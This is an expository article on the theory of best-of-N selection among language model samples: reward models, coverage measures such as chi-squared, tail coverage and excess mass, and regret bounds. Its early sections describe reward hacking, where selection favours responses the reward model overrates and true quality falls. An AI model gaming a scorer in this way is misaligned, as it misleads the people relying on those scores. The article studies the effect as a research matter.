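# Coverage limits on selecting among sampled language model responses

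## What does it mean to select among sampled responses?

A large language model responds to a text prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different responses, some better than others. One way to improve the output without retraining the model, called best-of-N, is to generate N responses, score them, and return the one that scores best.

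For example, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, collected 8,500 school arithmetic problems, such as sharing cookies among 16 people, each solvable in two to eight steps. They trained one model to write solutions and a second, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a given solution is correct. For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. However, the verifier's scores were only a rough guide to correctness, because its training labels marked a solution correct whenever the final answer was right, even if the reasoning was faulty.

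Larger systems now include this selection step. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) presents a model that both writes and checks proofs and reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with extra computation at run time. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes a loop in the same style, in which a model writes a pool of solutions, grades each one several times as 0, 0.5 or 1, reworks the solutions with the best averages, and finally returns the highest-scoring solution. The candidates can also be whole agent runs, in which a model calls tools and edits files. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes verifiers that assign a single number to each recorded run.

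### Base model, true reward, reward model

The base model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the fixed language model that generates the candidates. The probability that it answers prompt $x$ with the complete response $y$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the product of the probabilities of the response's successive tokens. For each prompt, the base model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. The theory considers one prompt at a time and drops $x$ from the notation. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that this loses no generality, since one can average over prompts at the end.

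The true reward $r^*(y)$ is the actual quality of a response, on a scale from 0 to some maximum $R_{\max}$. For a mathematics problem, it might be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. For a chat response, it might be how much people would like it. The selection rule has no access to the true reward. If it did, more candidates would never hurt. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts produces at least one correct solution in 100 draws with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%, and in 500 draws with probability above 99%, but the selection rule still has to pick out a correct one.

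The reward model $\hat r$, usually a language model itself, scores the responses as an imperfect substitute for the true reward. Practitioners accept its errors because, as *FUSE* (2026) notes, labels from human experts are slow and expensive to collect.

Best-of-N draws $y_1, \dots, y_N$ independently from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, computes $\hat r(y_i)$ for each, and returns the response with the largest value. With N = 1, this is ordinary sampling from the base model.

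### Reward hacking

When Cobbe and colleagues used this procedure with 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem grew to 400, then began to fall. They argued that a longer search is more likely to turn up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

This is reward hacking. Selection picks responses that the reward model overrates, so true reward falls while the score keeps rising. Despite the name, it requires no intent. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions. Every bidder estimates the item's value with some error, so the winning bid, which is the highest, tends to be too high. Likewise, a best-of-N winner is selected partly for its quality and partly because of an error in its favour.

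Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect systematically, in work that appeared at the ICML conference in 2023. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stand in for human judgement. Its verdicts on pairs of responses served as training data for smaller reward models, which then did the selecting. As N grew, the gold score of the selected response first rose and then fell. Their formula for the curve uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another; for best-of-N they take it to be $\log N - (N-1)/N$. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that the gold score follows

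$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and declines from there. They settled on this form with data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it at N up to 60,000, so the fit at large N was a real prediction.

Better reward models help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The best gold score reachable at any N grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies that quantity by only 1.4. (For the smallest of their reward models a plain logarithm fits almost as well, so the slowness is more certain than the exact form.)

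An overrated winner need not be a worse one, and the difference matters. Suppose the score equals the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward of a response then rises in a straight line with its score, with slope

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If noise and signal have equal variance, half of every gain in score is a real gain in quality, so drawing more responses never lowers quality. A decline requires a more harmful pattern of errors, such as errors concentrated among the highest scores.

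Such errors occur in practice. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six highly ranked reward models to score sets of 10,000 responses to mathematics and programming problems. Correct responses had the higher average score, but the scores of wrong responses often spread more widely. Suppose correct responses score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.7, and wrong ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1. If we draw one of each at random, the correct response scores higher 79% of the time. But the maximum of a large sample depends more on spread than on average, and by Yano and colleagues' approximation the highest-scoring wrong response matches the highest-scoring correct one at around N = 260.

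How bad this gets depends heavily on the scorer. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-N with N = 8,192 on the arithmetic problems from 2021, using the same base model with different reward models. Accuracy was 5.6% below the base model's own accuracy with the smallest reward model (1.4 billion parameters) and 13.1% above it with the largest (7 billion).

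### Regret and reward-model error

Huang and colleagues also supply the definitions for a theory of all this. A guarantee of performance needs a standard to measure against, and theirs is the comparator, $\pi^*$: a distribution over responses, usually one with high true reward. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected true reward of a response drawn from a distribution $\pi$, and $\hat\pi$ for the distribution of the response that the selection rule returns. The regret of the rule is

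$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r^*(y)\right].$$

For a mathematics problem, one natural comparator returns only correct solutions, in the same relative proportions as the base model. Its expected true reward is 1. A rule that returns a correct solution 80% of the time has an expected true reward of 0.8, so its regret is 0.2.

The comparator is left open, rather than fixed as the single best response that exists, because the base model might produce that response only once in a trillion draws, and then no practical rule could match it. This lets one theorem cover both demanding and modest standards. The bound depends on how well the base model covers the comparator's responses, so it is weaker for a demanding standard that the base model rarely meets.

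The remaining ingredient is the quality of the reward model. The reward-model error $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is the root-mean-square gap between the reward model and the true reward:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\hat r(y) - r^*(y)\right)^2\right].$$

The subscript on the expectation means that the average is taken over the base model's own responses, each weighted by how often the base model produces it. This fits the way people build reward models, which learn from what Sriraman and Block call "typical" outputs. It also means that a reward model can badly misjudge a rare response with almost no effect on the average.

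Best-of-N can be reliable at any N with one reward model and only at small N with another, even if both have the same average error. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and both models have an error of 0.01, so that $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$ is 0.0001. The first model is off by exactly 0.01 on every response, so the response it picks is always within 0.02 of the best one in the sample. The second scores almost everything perfectly, but gives the full score of 1 to a group of worthless responses that the base model produces once in 10,000 draws. If every other response scores at most 0.9, best-of-N picks a worthless response whenever the sample contains one. The chance of that is about 1% at N = 100, nearly 10% at N = 1,000 and 63% at N = 10,000.

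Sriraman and Block object to squared error because doubling every score changes the error but not which response best-of-N chooses, and because a numerical true reward may not exist where people only compare responses in pairs. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may therefore be conservative. They keep it because it is arguably the most common way to formalise the mismatch.

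### Counting draws

Stating a limit on selection also requires stating what a selection rule may do. Under sample-and-evaluate access, the rule may only draw whole responses from the base model and use each one's reward model score and base model likelihood. It may not inspect the base model's weights, steer a response partway through generation, or directly retrieve the highest-scoring of all possible responses. Its efficiency is measured by the number of responses it draws. Best-of-N meets these restrictions, as do many more elaborate rules, such as ones that accept or reject each candidate at random with a probability that depends on its score.

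Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) devised the framework in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* for models that score their own responses. It is restricted to drawing and evaluating responses because computing the likelihood of a given response is easy, while finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient general method for finding it is known.

Counting draws rather than seconds or processor operations gives results that apply to any language model, because the count does not depend on the model's architecture or hardware. It also makes impossibility proofs feasible. A rule that has received only N responses has no information about the others, and one can work out exactly how much this must worsen its performance. Optimisation theory has long measured algorithms in the same way, by how often they must query the function they are minimising. The number of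 draws is also a lower bound on running time, since every draw takes at least one step. But it is a crude measure, partly because it counts a ten-page proof the same as a one-line answer.

These definitions separate two questions. The first is how small the regret can get with unlimited draws. Unlimited draws reveal everything about the base model and the reward model, but not the true reward. In the earlier example, the rare group of responses that receives the full score could be worthless, in which case the reward model is wrong about them, or excellent, in which case it is right. Both possibilities are consistent with an error of at most 0.01 and produce exactly the same draws and scores, so no amount of sampling can distinguish them.

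The other question is how many draws it takes to reach the attainable level. This matters even with a perfect reward model, which can't pick a good response that hasn't been drawn. If one attempt in 100 is correct, it takes about 300 draws to have a 95% chance of at least one correct candidate. Best-of-N links the two questions, because a larger N adds both good candidates and candidates that the reward model overrates.

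The bounds on both are easier to compare using one set of numbers: rewards from 0 to 1, a reward-model error of 0.01, and a coverage coefficient of 100. The coefficient measures how much more likely the comparator's responses are under the comparator than under the base model. It is exactly 100 when the comparator consists of the base model's own correct solutions and the base model solves the problem once in 100 attempts. Calculations with these numbers omit the theorems' constant factors and logarithms, so they give orders of magnitude and do not predict the performance of any actual system.

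## How is coverage of good responses measured?

Every measure of coverage starts from the density ratio. For a response $y$, it is

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

the number of times likelier the response is under the comparator than under the base model. A response that the comparator gives one time in 10 and the base model one time in 1,000 has a density ratio of 100. The ratio varies from response to response, so a coverage measure has to summarise a whole collection of ratios, and the usual summaries can differ by factors of thousands.

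### The average ratio and the largest ratio

The coverage coefficient $C$ is the average density ratio over responses drawn from the comparator:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[w(y)\right].$$

The coverage coefficient equals 1 when the comparator is the base model itself, and rises as the comparator favours responses the base model rarely produces. A large coefficient therefore means poor coverage.

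Averaging over the comparator is the same as averaging over the base model with each response weighted by $w$. The base model's average of $w$ is 1, because the comparator's probabilities sum to 1. Hence

$$C - 1 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[w^2\right] - 1 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[(w-1)^2\right] = \chi^2(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The last expression is the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Huang and colleagues multiply it by one half, so their divergence is $(C-1)/2$, while Sriraman and Block leave the factor out. The coefficient $C$ is the same under both conventions, but for $C = 100$ the divergence is 49.5 under the first and 99 under the second.

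The uniform coverage coefficient $C_\infty$ is the largest density ratio over all responses:

$$C_\infty = \sup_y\, w(y).$$

A bound on $C_\infty$ applies to every response, including those that the comparator almost never gives.

### How much of the comparator lies beyond a threshold

Two further measures fix a threshold $M$. Tail coverage is the comparator's probability of a density ratio of at least $M$, and excess mass is the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds $M$ times the base model's probability:

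$$\text{Cov}_M = \Pr_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[w(y) \ge M\right], \qquad E_M = \sum_y \max\left\{\pi^*(y) - M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),\; 0\right\}.$$

Suppose the comparator gives some response with probability 0.3 and the base model gives it with probability 0.001. At $M = 100$, this response adds 0.3 to tail coverage but 0.2 to excess mass, because excess mass subtracts 100 times the base probability, or 0.1.

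A rule that draws $N$ responses and returns one of them can return $y$ only when $y$ is among the draws, which happens with probability at most $N\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The excess mass $E_N$ is the total probability that the comparator places above this level, and the rule cannot reproduce it. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, use this to show that no selection from $N$ draws can come closer to the comparator than $E_N$ in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

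### How the measures are ordered

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence belongs in the comparison too. It is the comparator's average of $\log w$. Since the logarithm is concave, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so the KL divergence is at most $\log C$. An average can't exceed a maximum, so $C \le C_\infty$. Together,

$$\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; \log C \;\le\; \log C_\infty.$$

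For the threshold measures, only responses with $w \ge M$ contribute to excess mass, so

$$E_M = \text{Cov}_M - M \Pr_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[w(y) \ge M\right] \;\le\; \text{Cov}_M \;\le\; \frac{C}{M}.$$

The final step uses Markov's inequality, by which a positive quantity with average $C$ is at least $M$ with probability at most $C/M$. A coefficient of 100 thus guarantees that at most 1% of the comparator's probability is on responses with density ratios of 10,000 or more.

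### Two examples with the same coefficient

In the first example, the base model solves a problem 1% of the time and the comparator consists of its correct solutions. Every correct response has a density ratio of 100 and every wrong one has a ratio of 0. $C$ and $C_\infty$ are therefore both 100, and the KL divergence is $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

In the second, responses fall into a common group and a rare group. The base model gives them probabilities 0.999999 and 0.000001, and the comparator gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Within each group the two distributions have the same proportions. The density ratio is then about 0.99 in the common group and 10,000 in the rare one, so

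$$C \approx 0.99 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 10{,}000 \approx 101, \qquad \text{KL} \approx 0.99 \log 0.99 + 0.01 \log 10{,}000 \approx 0.08.$$

| Measure | Correct 1% of the time | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ | 100 | 101 |
| $C_\infty$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 4.6 | 0.08 |
| Tail coverage at $M = 50$ | 1 | 0.01 |
| Excess mass at $M = 50$ | 0.5 | 0.00995 |
| Tail coverage at $M = 1{,}000$ | 0 | 0.01 |
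| Excess mass at $M = 1{,}000$ | 0 | 0.009 |

These two cases have nearly the same coverage coefficient, but a single draw from the base model performs very differently in each. In the first, it is wrong 99% of the time. In the second, it does almost as well as the comparator, because the two distributions differ by only 0.01 in total variation. With rewards between 0 and 1, its regret is therefore at most 0.01.

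The coefficient $C$ can't distinguish a moderate ratio on every response from an enormous ratio on 1% of the comparator's responses. $C_\infty$ depends only on the largest ratio, however rarely the comparator produces that response. The KL divergence understates rare, extreme ratios because it takes their logarithm. A ratio of 10,000 counts as 9.2, and a group with 1% of the comparator's probability adds very little to the total. The threshold measures distinguish a moderate ratio everywhere from a rare, enormous one, but each gives a curve over all values of $M$ rather than a single number.

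Which summary is most misleading depends on how closely one needs to match the comparator. Block and Polyanskiy show that a number of draws of order $e^{\text{KL}/\varepsilon}$, $\chi^2/\varepsilon$ or $C_\infty$ is enough to come within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of it, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the rare-group example with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, these estimates are about 60, 5,000 and 10,000 draws, although one draw is enough. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, they are about 14 million, 20,000 and 10,000, and about 5,000 draws are needed. The KL divergence therefore gives the best of the three estimates for the loose target and by far the worst for the strict one.

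Sriraman and Block call the use of chi-squared "somewhat ad hoc" and prefer excess mass. $C$ is the measure that pairs with a squared reward-model error, which is the argument for using it.

### When the average and the maximum agree

With binary rewards, where a response is either correct or not, the natural comparator is the base model conditioned on giving a correct response. If the base model is correct with probability $p$, this conditioning multiplies the probability of every correct response by $1/p$. Every response the comparator can give therefore has density ratio $1/p$, so the average ratio, $C$, equals the maximum, $C_\infty$.

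This is also the easiest comparator to cover among those that are always correct. Any such comparator puts all its probability on correct responses, to which the base model gives a total probability of only $p$. Its density ratio within that set therefore averages $1/p$ under the base model. $C$ depends on the mean square of the ratio, which is lowest when the ratio is the same for every correct response. A comparator that always gives one particular proof, which the base model writes once in a billion attempts, has $C = C_\infty = 10^9$ even if the model solves the problem half the time with other proofs.

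Graded rewards are different because a comparator can raise the probabilities of better responses by different factors. Suppose responses have quality levels from 0 to 20, and each level is one-eighth as likely as the one below under the base model but one-quarter as likely under the comparator. The density ratio at level $k$ is then about $0.86 \times 2^k$, and its maximum, $C_\infty$, is roughly 900,000. But the comparator produces a top-level response less than once in a trillion draws, and $C$ is only 1.29. Ten more levels would multiply $C_\infty$ by about 1,000 and leave $C$ at 1.29.

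Huang and colleagues point to this pattern in softmax policies, which set probabilities in proportion to the exponential of a score, as language models do for each token. If the comparator multiplies such a distribution by another exponential, and so becomes more sharply peaked on high rewards, $C_\infty$ can be exponentially large while $C$ stays nearly constant. (A comparator peaked so sharply that it gives only one response is back to a single ratio, and the two coefficients agree again.)

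Longer responses can have much larger density ratios because the ratio of a whole response is the product of the ratios of its tokens. If a comparator is 1% more likely than the sampled model to choose each of 2,000 tokens, its ratio on the full response is about 440 million. For this reason, Sriraman and Block consider a bounded $C_\infty$ unlikely for reasonable comparators outside the binary case.

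### The coverage principle

Developers commonly judge a model in pre-training by its average log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to text from the data. Raising this average is equivalent to lowering the KL divergence between the data distribution and the model, since the two differ only by a constant and a sign. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coverage Principle* that average log-likelihood can be a poor guide to how well the model will do under best-of-N, and they propose tail coverage instead. In their setting, the data distribution is the comparator and the trained model is the base model.

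They prefer tail coverage because it bounds the regret of best-of-N from above and below when the scorer is perfect. For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most $\text{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$ if $\text{Cov}_M$ is at most one half and $N$ is at least $2M\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For any $N$, there is also a reward function that makes the regret at least $\text{Cov}_{2N}/2$. This function gives reward 1 to responses whose density ratio is at least $2N$ and 0 to all others. The comparator's expected reward is then $\text{Cov}_{2N}$. Each draw from the base model has reward 1 with probability at most $\text{Cov}_{2N}/(2N)$, so $N$ draws include a rewarded response with probability at most $\text{Cov}_{2N}/2$.

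The KL divergence is the mean of $\log w$, and tail coverage describes its whole distribution. The mean does put some limit on the tail:

$$\text{Cov}_M \le \frac{\text{KL}}{\log M - 1 + 1/M}.$$

For the rare-group example at $M = 10{,}000$, this gives 0.01, which is almost exactly right. Chen and colleagues use a pair of distributions of the same form to show that the bound can't be improved much in general. For the example with 1% correct, the bound falls below 0.01 only once $M$ reaches about $10^{200}$, although the true tail coverage is zero for every $M$ above 100. With a perfect scorer, about 460 draws are enough to find a correct response 99% of the time in that example.

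The gap grows with the length of responses. The KL divergence of a response is a sum over its tokens, so it tends to grow in proportion to length, and the bound predicts that the number of draws needed grows exponentially with length. The divergence can also be infinite when little harm is done. Suppose an event has probability 0.001 and the training set has 1,000 examples. There is a 37% chance that the event never appears in the training set, in which case the model that best fits the data gives it probability zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, while tail coverage is only 0.001 at any threshold.

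Chen and colleagues prove that this is typical of models that maximise likelihood. Their bound on tail coverage doesn't explicitly depend on response length, and part of it shrinks as the threshold rises. Training on average log-likelihood produces good tail coverage sooner than it produces a low KL divergence, which they call the coverage principle. The argument is that each training example to which a model gives $M$ times too little probability lowers its log-likelihood by $\log M$, so a model with many such examples can't be the best fit. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the data distribution and that training finds the exact maximum. They show that the dependence on length can return with stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method used in practice.

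They train small transformers to write paths through layered graphs. In one experiment, the correct path follows one rule for 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule for the other 10%, and the model can't determine which rule applies. The KL divergence improves throughout training, while tail coverage improves and then worsens. For large $N$, tail coverage predicts the share of problems solved within $N$ attempts better than the KL divergence does.

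Simple arithmetic reproduces the effect. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two candidate paths has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats and solves 99.9% of problems within 10 attempts. A 90–10 split fits better on average, with a divergence of 0.33 nats, but the rarer kind of graph has a density ratio of 10. Tail coverage at $M = 10$ rises from 0 to 0.1, and the share of problems solved within 10 attempts drops to 96.5%.

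In the other experiment, the number of intermediate layers is 8, 16 or 24. The KL divergence at the end of training grows in proportion to path length, while tail coverage stays the same. This happens because part of the training data follows a rule too hard for the model to learn. Each graph that follows this rule adds more to the divergence if its path is longer, but counts only once in tail coverage. Chen and colleagues built both tasks to expose these effects, so the results show that average log-likelihood can mislead, but not how often it does so for large models trained on ordinary text.

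Tail coverage has problems of its own. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, object that it jumps at the threshold and treats every ratio above it alike. Suppose the data distribution gives an outcome probability 0.99 and a model gives it 0.099. The density ratio is exactly 10, so tail coverage at $M = 10$ is 0.99. If the true probability is 0.989 instead, the ratio is 9.99 and tail coverage is 0. Telling these two worlds apart takes a great many samples, and by making the difference smaller one can defeat any fixed number. (Excess mass at $M = 10$ is zero in both, so it doesn't jump here.)

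Aiyer and colleagues conclude that no procedure can reliably rank two models by tail coverage from a finite sample unless density ratios stay a margin away from the threshold and no possible outcome is too rare. Ranking by KL divergence, or by a family of divergences that includes $\log C$, is also unreliable because events too rare to appear in the sample can determine which model ranks higher.

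Chen and colleagues choose among training checkpoints using a substitute for coverage that needs only the models' probabilities. They compare each checkpoint with every other, counting the held-out responses to which the other assigns at least $N$ times as much probability. They then pick the checkpoint whose largest count is smallest. On the graph task, this method picked better checkpoints for repeated sampling than choosing the lowest KL divergence did.

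### Estimating coverage with a checker

In the binary case, coverage is far easier to measure with a reliable checker, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. One samples many responses to a prompt, and the fraction that are correct estimates $p$. For the natural comparator, $C = 1/p$.

Researchers usually report the result as pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ responses is correct, which is $1 - (1-p)^k$. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) samples 256 solutions per problem and uses the standard estimator: if $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, then

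$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that include a correct one. With 3 correct solutions out of 256, the estimate of $C$ is about 85, and that of pass@64 is 58%.

Many of these papers call pass@k itself "coverage". *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) uses the term this way and describes pass@k as the primary metric of a model's reasoning capacity. High coverage in this sense is good, whereas a high $C$ or a high tail coverage is bad.

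The estimate is least certain where coverage is poorest. If none of 256 samples is correct, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that $p$ is below about 1.2%, so $C$ is above about 86, with no upper bound. If none of 1,024 samples is correct, the lower bound on $C$ rises to about 340. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used 1,024 responses per question to evaluate a Qwen model on 377 programming problems. The base model produced at least one correct response for 238 problems, and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code the count was 228. The trained model lost 22 problems and gained 12. Coverage is defined for each prompt, so an average over prompts can hide large changes in both directions.

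The checker also determines what counts as covered. Chen and colleagues distinguish coverage of whole responses from coverage of final answers. If only the answer matters, the base model may reach it by many derivations that the comparator would never produce, so answer-level tail coverage is never larger than response-level tail coverage and can be much smaller. But an answer check can accept faulty solutions. If a checker wrongly accepts one bad solution in 1,000, a problem that the model can't solve at all will appear solved in 64% of runs with 1,024 samples.

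## How much reward stays out of reach at any sample size?

Even with unlimited draws, a selection rule can't learn where the reward model is wrong. Huang and colleagues prove that this alone leaves some regret. For any selection rule, there is a case in which

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}.$$

With a coverage coefficient of 100 and a reward-model error of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.025. Halving that value requires a reward model with half the error or a comparator with a quarter of the coverage coefficient. More sampling can't lower it, because the number of draws does not appear in the formula.

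The order of choices in the theorem matters. One first fixes the prompt and the base model, then the selection rule, then a number $C$ between 16 and the largest coverage coefficient that any distribution can have relative to that base model. One then chooses the true reward, the reward model and the comparator, keeping the reward-model error at $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ and the comparator's coefficient at or below $C$. Every rule therefore has a bad case, though some other rule would do well on it. In the example below, a rule that happens to favour the right responses loses nothing.

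For the bound to hold, the comparator must be among the last things chosen. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) calls the bound a "regret skyline" and restates it without the minimum of 16 or any mention of when the comparator is chosen. The restated bound would be false if the comparator could be anything fixed in advance, because a rule that returns a single draw has no regret against the base model, whose coefficient is 1.

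### Two sets with the same scores

A small construction shows where the loss comes from. Take two separate sets of responses, A and B, and let the base model give each a total probability of $1/C$. The reward model gives every response in both sets the same score $s$, and nothing elsewhere scores higher. The true reward equals the score everywhere except in one of the two sets, where it is higher by a hidden bonus

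$$b = \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C}.$$

The comparator is the base model restricted to the set with the bonus. Its density ratio is $C$ on every response it gives, so its coverage coefficient is exactly $C$. The mean squared error of the reward model is the probability of that set times the squared bonus:

$$\frac{1}{C} \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2\, C = \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2.$$

Both quantities therefore have the required values, whichever set has the bonus.

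The rule's draws, likelihoods and scores are also the same whichever set has the bonus, so the rule returns a response from A with the same probability in both cases, and likewise for B. Those two probabilities add up to at most 1, which means that at least one of them is at most one half. Put the bonus in that set. The comparator's expected true reward is $s + b$. The rule's is at most $s + b/2$, because it collects the bonus at most half the time and nothing outside the two sets is worth more than $s$. Hence

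$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{b}{2} = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C}}{2}.$$

With the shared numbers, each set has a probability of 1%, the hidden bonus is 0.1 and the regret is at least 0.05. For instance, every response in A and B might score 0.8, while those in one of the sets are really worth 0.9. A million draws would include about 10,000 responses from each set and still give no hint as to which is better. A rule that always picks from A loses 0.1 if the bonus is in B and nothing if it is in A. Tossing a coin loses 0.05 either way, and no rule has a better guarantee. (A rule that could submit one response from each set and count the better one would lose nothing here. For $k$ submissions in general, *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves a limit smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, plus the reward model's error on the best response.)

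Using more sets nearly doubles the loss. We can divide all the responses into 100 sets of probability 1% each, give them all the same score and hide the bonus in one. The rule puts at most 1% of its probability on at least one set, and if that set has the bonus, the regret can be as high as 0.099.

The bonus grows with $\sqrt{C}$ because a rarer set can contain larger errors without changing the average. At $C = 10{,}000$, each set has a probability of 0.0001 and the bonus is 1, the whole reward range. This is the earlier example of a group of responses that might be either worthless or excellent. For larger $C$, the bonus can't grow any further and the construction no longer works as it stands. A less accurate reward model reaches this limit at a much smaller $C$. Jain and colleagues use an error of 0.35 in a worked example, which on a scale from 0 to 1 would allow a bonus of 1 at a $C$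 of only about 8.

### The general proof

The proof by Huang and colleagues has the same core: a reward model that carries no information, and a true reward chosen to suit the rule's weakness. They set every score to zero. Write $w$ for the comparator's density ratio to the base model and $\hat w$ for that of the rule's output. They then choose the true reward

$$r^* = \hat r + \varepsilon_{\text{RM}} \cdot \frac{w - \hat w}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[(w - \hat w)^2\right]}}.$$

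This adds reward where the comparator puts more probability than the rule does, and subtracts it where the rule puts more. The denominator makes the mean squared error exactly $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$. Since all the scores are equal, the regret works out to

$$\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[(w - \hat w)^2\right]},$$

and what remains is to find a comparator that differs enough from the rule's output.

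If the rule's output itself has a coverage coefficient above $C/8$, the base model serves as the comparator. Then $w = 1$ everywhere, and the expectation under the root equals the rule's coefficient minus 1. That is more than $C/8 - 1$, which is at least $C/16$ once $C$ is 16 or more, and the square root of $1/16$ is the quarter in the theorem. (The appendix begins from $C \ge 8$, but this step needs the 16 of the main statement.)

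If the rule's coefficient is at most $C/8$, the comparator is a mixture of the base model and the distribution with the largest coefficient, weighted so that the mixture's coefficient is between $C/2$ and $C$. The expectation is then at least $C/8$, so the regret is at least $0.35\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C}$. A rule can therefore incur regret by moving far from the base model when the base model is better, or by staying close to it when a more distant distribution is better.

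The formula for $r^*$ can produce values below 0 or far above 1, although the framework confines true rewards to the range from 0 to $R_{\max}$. For some base models, the bound fails if rewards must stay within that range. Suppose a base model has only two possible responses, one with a probability of one in a billion. A comparator with a coefficient of at most 100 can give the rare response only about 0.03% of the time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a single draw then falls short of the comparator's expected reward by at most about 0.0003, far less than the theorem's 0.025. The proof gets its larger figure by assigning the rare response a reward of about 316.

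The two-set construction avoids this by keeping every reward within range as long as $s + b$ is at most 1. It requires only that the base model have two sets of responses with probability $1/C$ each. Such sets are easy to find if the model spreads its probability over many long responses, but not if it gives the same short answer 99.9% of the time, at least for $C = 100$.

### From the base model's errors to the comparator's

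The lower bound would mean little if the unavoidable loss were really much larger. To bound it from above, one has to convert an error averaged over the base model's responses into an error averaged over some other distribution's responses. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, does this in one line. For any distribution $\pi$ with density ratio $w_\pi$ and coverage coefficient $C_\pi$,

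$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left|\hat r - r^*\right| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[w_\pi \left|\hat r - r^*\right|\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[w_\pi^2\right]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[(\hat r - r^*)^2\right]} = \sqrt{C_\pi\, \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}.$$

If a reward model has an error of 0.01 on the base model's responses, its average error on responses from a comparator with a coefficient of 100 is therefore at most 0.1.

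Suppose a rule has unlimited draws, knows $C$, and returns a response from the distribution with the highest expected score among those with a coverage coefficient of at most $C$. The comparator is one of these distributions, so its expected score is no higher than the rule's. On average, the comparator's true reward exceeds its score by at most 0.1, and the rule's true reward falls short of its score by at most 0.1. The regret is therefore at most 0.2, or $2\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C}$ in general, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz once to the difference $w - \hat w$ reduces the factor of 2 to $\sqrt 2$ and the bound of 0.2 to about 0.14. The true reward in the general proof is the one that makes this inequality an equality, so both bounds come from the same calculation.

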